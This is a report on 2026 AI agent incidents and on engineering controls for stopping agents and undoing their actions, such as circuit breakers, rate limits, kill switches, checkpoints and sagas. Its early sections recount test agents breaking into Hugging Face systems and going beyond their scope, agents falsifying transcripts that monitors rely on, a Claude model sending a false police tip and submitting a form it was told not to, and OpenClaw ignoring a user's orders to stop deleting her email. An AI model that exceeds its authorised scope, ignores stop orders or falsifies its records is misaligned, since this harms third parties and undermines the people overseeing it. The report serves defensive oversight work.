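| 19 July | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
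| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its own staff first saw signs of trouble. The alert that led to the discovery concerned OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

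Part of the problem was incomplete monitoring. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that they might be going beyond their task. During the attack, one described it as "potentially outside intended scope".

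But an earlier alert might not have been enough. On 27 June, the responders traced the suspicious activity to the test and learned of the message board, but the test continued. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before the pause. That is a long time when an agent can delete a database in seconds, but the agents at Hugging Face took nearly 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

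OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. These monitors need reliable records, but METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although only on a small scale. A monitor that read only those transcripts could have been misled.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest in April. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

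Anthropic later found a fourth incident. According to SecurityWeek, that session ended only when the model ran out of its computing budget. In 87% of its reasoning, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise, and in only 1% did it consider that they might belong to someone else. A monitor with a list of permitted targets could have caught the mistake from the model's actions, even though there were very few admissions of wrongdoing to find in its reasoning. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to include the scope of each exercise in their monitors' instructions, and to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

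In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases from its tests and internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal. The best-known is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

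Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The tip had been marked as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This error would have been hard to catch with several of the methods above. Inventing tasks for web pages sounds harmless, so a company that monitored its agents according to risk might have paid little attention to this agent. The agent normally filled in forms, so comparing its actions with a baseline would probably have raised no alert. A fixed rule that held every form on a live website for review could have caught the error. It would also have stopped another run that The Tribune describes, in which Haiku 4.5 submitted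 a form despite instructions to stop before that step.

Anthropic has ended the automated process that sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also restricted live internet access across its internal tests until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

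## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

A monitor's alert prevents damage only if something then stops the agent, and a person may take minutes or hours to do that. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically by cutting off calls or actions once errors pass a set limit.

### The circuit breaker

Engineers first used circuit breakers in software to protect struggling services from their callers. The breaker is a small program between the two. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states, named after an electrical circuit, in which current flows when the circuit is closed. With example limits filled in, it works like this:

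1. **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. If five calls fail within 60 seconds, it opens. Otherwise the count returns to zero when the 60 seconds are up.
2. **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service. After 30 seconds it becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open:** The breaker lets three trial calls through. If all three succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens for another 30 seconds.

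If 100 agents each retry a failed service once a second, the service receives 6,000 calls in the first minute. A single circuit breaker shared by all the agents cuts that to about ten, which gives the service a chance to recover.

This design relies on failed calls returning errors, but when an agent acts on a false belief, its calls usually succeed. In the pay-2 outage, the tool that isolated the payment server worked without error, so a breaker that counted errors from that tool would have stayed closed and let further calls through.

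### What to count

Some warning signs are easy to count because they require no judgment about the agent's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests limiting the number of steps in a task, such as to 50, and checking for several steps in a row that change nothing. It also suggests stopping the agent if it repeats a recent tool call with the same arguments. This last check will miss an agent that changes one word of a search each time, and it will unnecessarily stop one that checks every minute whether a long job has finished.

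Some developers leave out even basic limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential endless loops. The failures affected 47 projects, and 69% of the failures involved unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents.

An agent that is wrong but efficient will trip none of these limits. To catch it, a breaker has to count the effects of its actions, or signs that somebody disagrees with them:

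| What to count | Example limit | Error it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with serious effects | Three servers isolated in ten minutes | Defence agents acting on a false alert |
| Corrections by staff | Three of the last ten refunds | A refund agent that misread the returns policy |
| Missing signals | Alerts fall by half with no planned change | Agents that have shut down the systems that send alerts |

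The last row comes from a scenario in *Cascading Failures*, a training course from the security company Snyk. In the scenario, agents cut a company's computing capacity so far that overloaded systems stop reporting problems. A monitoring agent receives fewer alerts and reports success.

The count also has to be connected to something that stops the agent. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) examined version 0.2.16 of LangChain and found that its standard agent loop had no stopping condition for a safety warning. If a developer added a second model to review each step, the agent received that model's warning as more text to read, and the developer had to write extra code to make the warning halt the agent.

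### Rate limits and compartments

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, whether or not anything looks wrong. In a common design, the agent has an allowance of b actions, which refills at r actions a minute. Over T minutes it can take at most

b + r × T

actions. The table applies this to an agent that could otherwise take two actions a second, with an allowance of 20 that refills at one a minute:

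| Time until the agent stops | Actions without a limit | Actions with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 30 |
| 2 hours | 14,400 | 140 |
| 15 hours | 108,000 | 920 |

If each wrong action costs $10, a two-hour delay costs $1,400 with the limit instead of $144,000 without it. The limit slows legitimate work just as much, so a job of 1,000 actions would take more than 16 hours. A tight limit therefore makes sense for deletions and payments, and a loose one for reading.

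Isolation limits how far an error can spread, rather than how fast. Suppose a company has 100 servers, and its defence agents can disconnect any of them. If the company divides the servers into ten equal compartments, each with its own agents and credentials, a mistake in one compartment can take down at most ten servers. But if a single detection agent sends alerts to all ten compartments, one false alert can still take down all 100. Memory shared between compartments creates the same weakness.

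Parts of a system that can fail independently also need separate breakers. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for a database split across several machines, because errors from one machine could trip it and block access to the healthy ones.

### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher who had told it to wait for her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue's instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. In her post, which Willison reproduces, she says its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's context, and that this removed her instruction.

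At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. One of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the computer. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

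Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. "Entire inbox" may overstate the loss, because the command to trash older mail would have spared newer messages, and people can often recover mail from the trash.

Yue's messages probably failed because the software passed them to the model as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, a message sent while the agent is working guides its next step by default. Only certain phrases, sent by themselves, abort the run. Version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases (OpenClaw, 2026).

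The longer list would have helped Yue, but a frightened user may type something that isn't on it, such as "leave my email alone". A stop button would be more reliable. The FAQ also tells users to end background processes by asking the agent to kill them, but that is unlikely to work if the agent is ignoring the user. Restarting the software is also risky because OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents, sometimes even after a forced shutdown. This is useful after a crash, but it can also restart work that the user killed the process to stop.

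### What a working stop has to reach

*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop must rely on controls the agent can't change or get around. It also describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop mechanism therefore has to check who is giving the order.

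For the defence agents in the pay-2 case, a full stop might go like this:

1. An engineer presses a stop button. A separate program, which the agents can't modify, confirms the engineer's identity and blocks new tool calls.
2. It revokes the agents' credentials, including any they passed to sub-agents.
3. It cancels queued and scheduled jobs, and ends the sub-agents and programs that the agents started.
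4. It checks for anything still running or able to restart.
5. It gives the engineer a list of unfinished changes, such as servers that are still isolated.

Most of these steps appear in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which adds that stopping an agent can trigger an action. If a scheduled job starts a replacement whenever the agent's regular signal stops, someone has to disable that job before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Just switching the agents off would leave pay-2 isolated, so customers still couldn't pay.

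Stopping an agent but missing one of its sub-agents can be worse than not stopping it at all, since Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents may keep running unseen after their supervisor has gone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also cancel every credential derived from it. This can cut off agents that are still needed. Suppose an orchestrator delegates to agents B and C, and both delegate to D. Cancelling everything below B also cuts off D, which C still needs. *VERA* (2026) would revoke access only from agents that no longer have any valid chain of authority, so D would keep its access. But D might still be working on a task from B, which the company would have to cancel separately.

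A tool call already under way is harder to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks using small programs with no language model. In every framework, at least one kind of tool call could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled.

Approval gates had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, and in all five, another action scheduled for the same step went ahead during the pause. Rejection then came too late to stop the other action. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as a gate took effect while it was waiting, but none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

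How often this happens depends on whether models request several actions at once. On ten tasks written to test this, GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the gap is probably a rare problem in everyday use. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action is supposed to pass through. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't block an action that bypasses it.

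### Checkpoints and backups

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public descriptions of agent systems and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two and a partial account in another 38. The systems may have better controls than their descriptions show, but a buyer would have trouble finding out.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rolling back means returning to it. Many coding agents make checkpoints automatically, but *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that these generally cover only the files in the project folder, not running programs, active services or files elsewhere on the computer.

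Frequent checkpoints can slow a task down. In the tests in *RippleCP* (2026), saving one took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7. Saving one before each of 300 actions would add 22 minutes to a task. *DeltaBox* (2026) reduces both times to milliseconds. It restores files and the memory of running programs together, because a program whose memory still refers to files created after the checkpoint may try to use them when they no longer exist.

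For shared data, a company can use versioned storage, which keeps the old copy whenever someone changes or deletes an item. This only helps if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete old versions. Backups should be in a separate account for the same reason. According to Railway, PocketOS got its data back from disaster backups that Railway kept elsewhere. The company must also keep backups for longer than an error might go unnoticed. If an agent corrupts records for six weeks before anyone notices, 30 days of backups will contain only corrupted versions of the records it damaged first.

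### Staging changes before they take effect

It is often easier to hold back a change than to reverse it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat an agent's whole task as a transaction, a set of changes that the system accepts or rejects together:

1. The agent's file changes go into a private copy. The agent can see them, but nobody else can.
2. Emails, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
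3. The system records which earlier results each step used.
4. Before anything takes effect, it checks the combined changes against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's rules.
5. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the changes together can reveal harm that checking each step alone would miss. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work but deleted far too many files. The deletions had been made only in the private copy, so the system discarded them. A mail tool with the same feature could have stopped OpenClaw before any of Yue's messages moved.

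The researchers built 45 risky tasks, and an agent with no protection completed the harmful action in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks centred on the kinds of harm that Cordon was designed to catch, so it is unlikely to stop every harmful action in ordinary use. In a separate test of five failed runs, rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on whether work could resume succeeded.

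Staging suits work that doesn't depend on a response from an outside system. If an agent needs a flight's booking number to reserve a hotel, for example, it can't leave the flight booking in an outbox. Cordon also can't recall an action after releasing it. If a tool can't provide a description of its effects, Cordon either blocks it or records it as outside Cordon's protection.

### Compensating for what can't be undone

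Once a payment has gone out, the sender can only ask for a refund. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. It may take days and may not cover a fee. Similarly, an apology for a mistaken email doesn't make the recipient forget the email.

The standard method for longer tasks is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step has a matching compensation, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that the conference is full, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

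*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to teams of agents. It saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so it can work out a compensation even if the original agent is no longer available. According to *POLAR* (2026), language models write the compensations in SagaLLM, so the compensations can be wrong too. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of its agents' actions, and an undo agent can reverse them if a repair makes things worse.

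Recovery would be easier if services specified in advance which actions they could reverse. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service offer an "undo" call and return any deadline for using it along with the result. If an airline allows cancellation for 24 hours and a hotel for six, the agent's software can calculate that it has six hours to cancel the whole trip.

Rolling back an agent can also cause it to repeat an outside action. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of paying, so it pays again. Payment services often prevent this by ignoring a second request that carries the same identifier. *ACRFence* (2026) found that restored agents produce different tool calls from the originals, which gets past such checks. The list of completed payments therefore has to be kept outside the agent's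 own history, so that the rollback doesn't erase it.

### When the false belief survives

The opposite problem arises when a company restores its systems but not the agent's memory. In Snyk's scenario, an update to a billing tool changes the units it uses to report server utilization, so servers running at 30% to 80% of capacity appear to be at 3% to 8%. A planning agent records in its memory that the servers are badly underused, other agents shut many of them down, and the planning agent records the cost reduction as a success.

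If engineers restore the servers and fix the billing tool, the planning agent still has the false conclusion in its memory, along with a record that acting on it worked. The next time it plans, it proposes the same cuts. Snyk recommends marking every memory entry from the incident as invalid, which requires a record of where each entry came from.

Deleting the original entry may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a rollback also cover summaries, search indexes, saved plans and anything else derived from the entry. It advises isolating these items before deleting them, because they are evidence of how the incident happened.

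Engineers can test the repair on a copy of the system before restarting the agent. *SecondChance* (2026) uses a similar method as a benchmark, restoring an agent to the moment just after an error and testing whether it recovers. For the planning agent, the engineers would restore its cleaned-up memory and see whether it proposed the cuts again.

### When stopping causes harm

A breaker that opens too easily can do more harm than the errors it counts. Suppose a group of agents makes 200 calls a minute through the example breaker, and 1% of calls fail at random. These random failures will reach the limit of five in a minute about three times an hour. Raising the limit to ten reduces this to about once every 17 days, and if the service went down, ten calls would still fail within three seconds. But an agent that makes six calls a minute could never reach ten failures in a minute. A limit on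 the share of calls that fail, applied only after a minimum number of calls, works better across different agents.

Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. An agent that has charged a customer but not yet placed the order has done more harm than one that never started. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, by a co-founder of the software company Diagrid, recommends durable execution, which saves progress at each step so an agent that fails at step nine of ten can resume there. Khan tested Temporal, a durable-execution system, and found that it didn't repeat completed work after a restart, but cancelled actions could still take effect. Resuming at step nine also keeps any false information from step three, so durable execution is better for recovering from crashes than from mistakes.

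The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend that agents keep some of their functions when others fail. A common way to do this is to have the software return a fallback, such as a stored or default answer, when a breaker opens. An ordinary program can be written to expect this, but an agent may take the answer as fact, as the detection agent did with the empty list in the pay-2 case. A breaker in front of an agent should therefore return an explicit message that the information is unavailable.

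A fallback that sends work elsewhere can overload whatever receives it. Suppose three servers share traffic equally and each is at 60% of capacity. If a breaker cuts one off, the other two rise to 90%. If all three had started at 70%, the remaining two would rise to 105%, and their breakers might open too. The company could prevent this by rejecting some requests until the first server recovers. Similarly, if a breaker sends all of a refund agent's 100 daily requests to one employee, that employee may start approving them without reading them.
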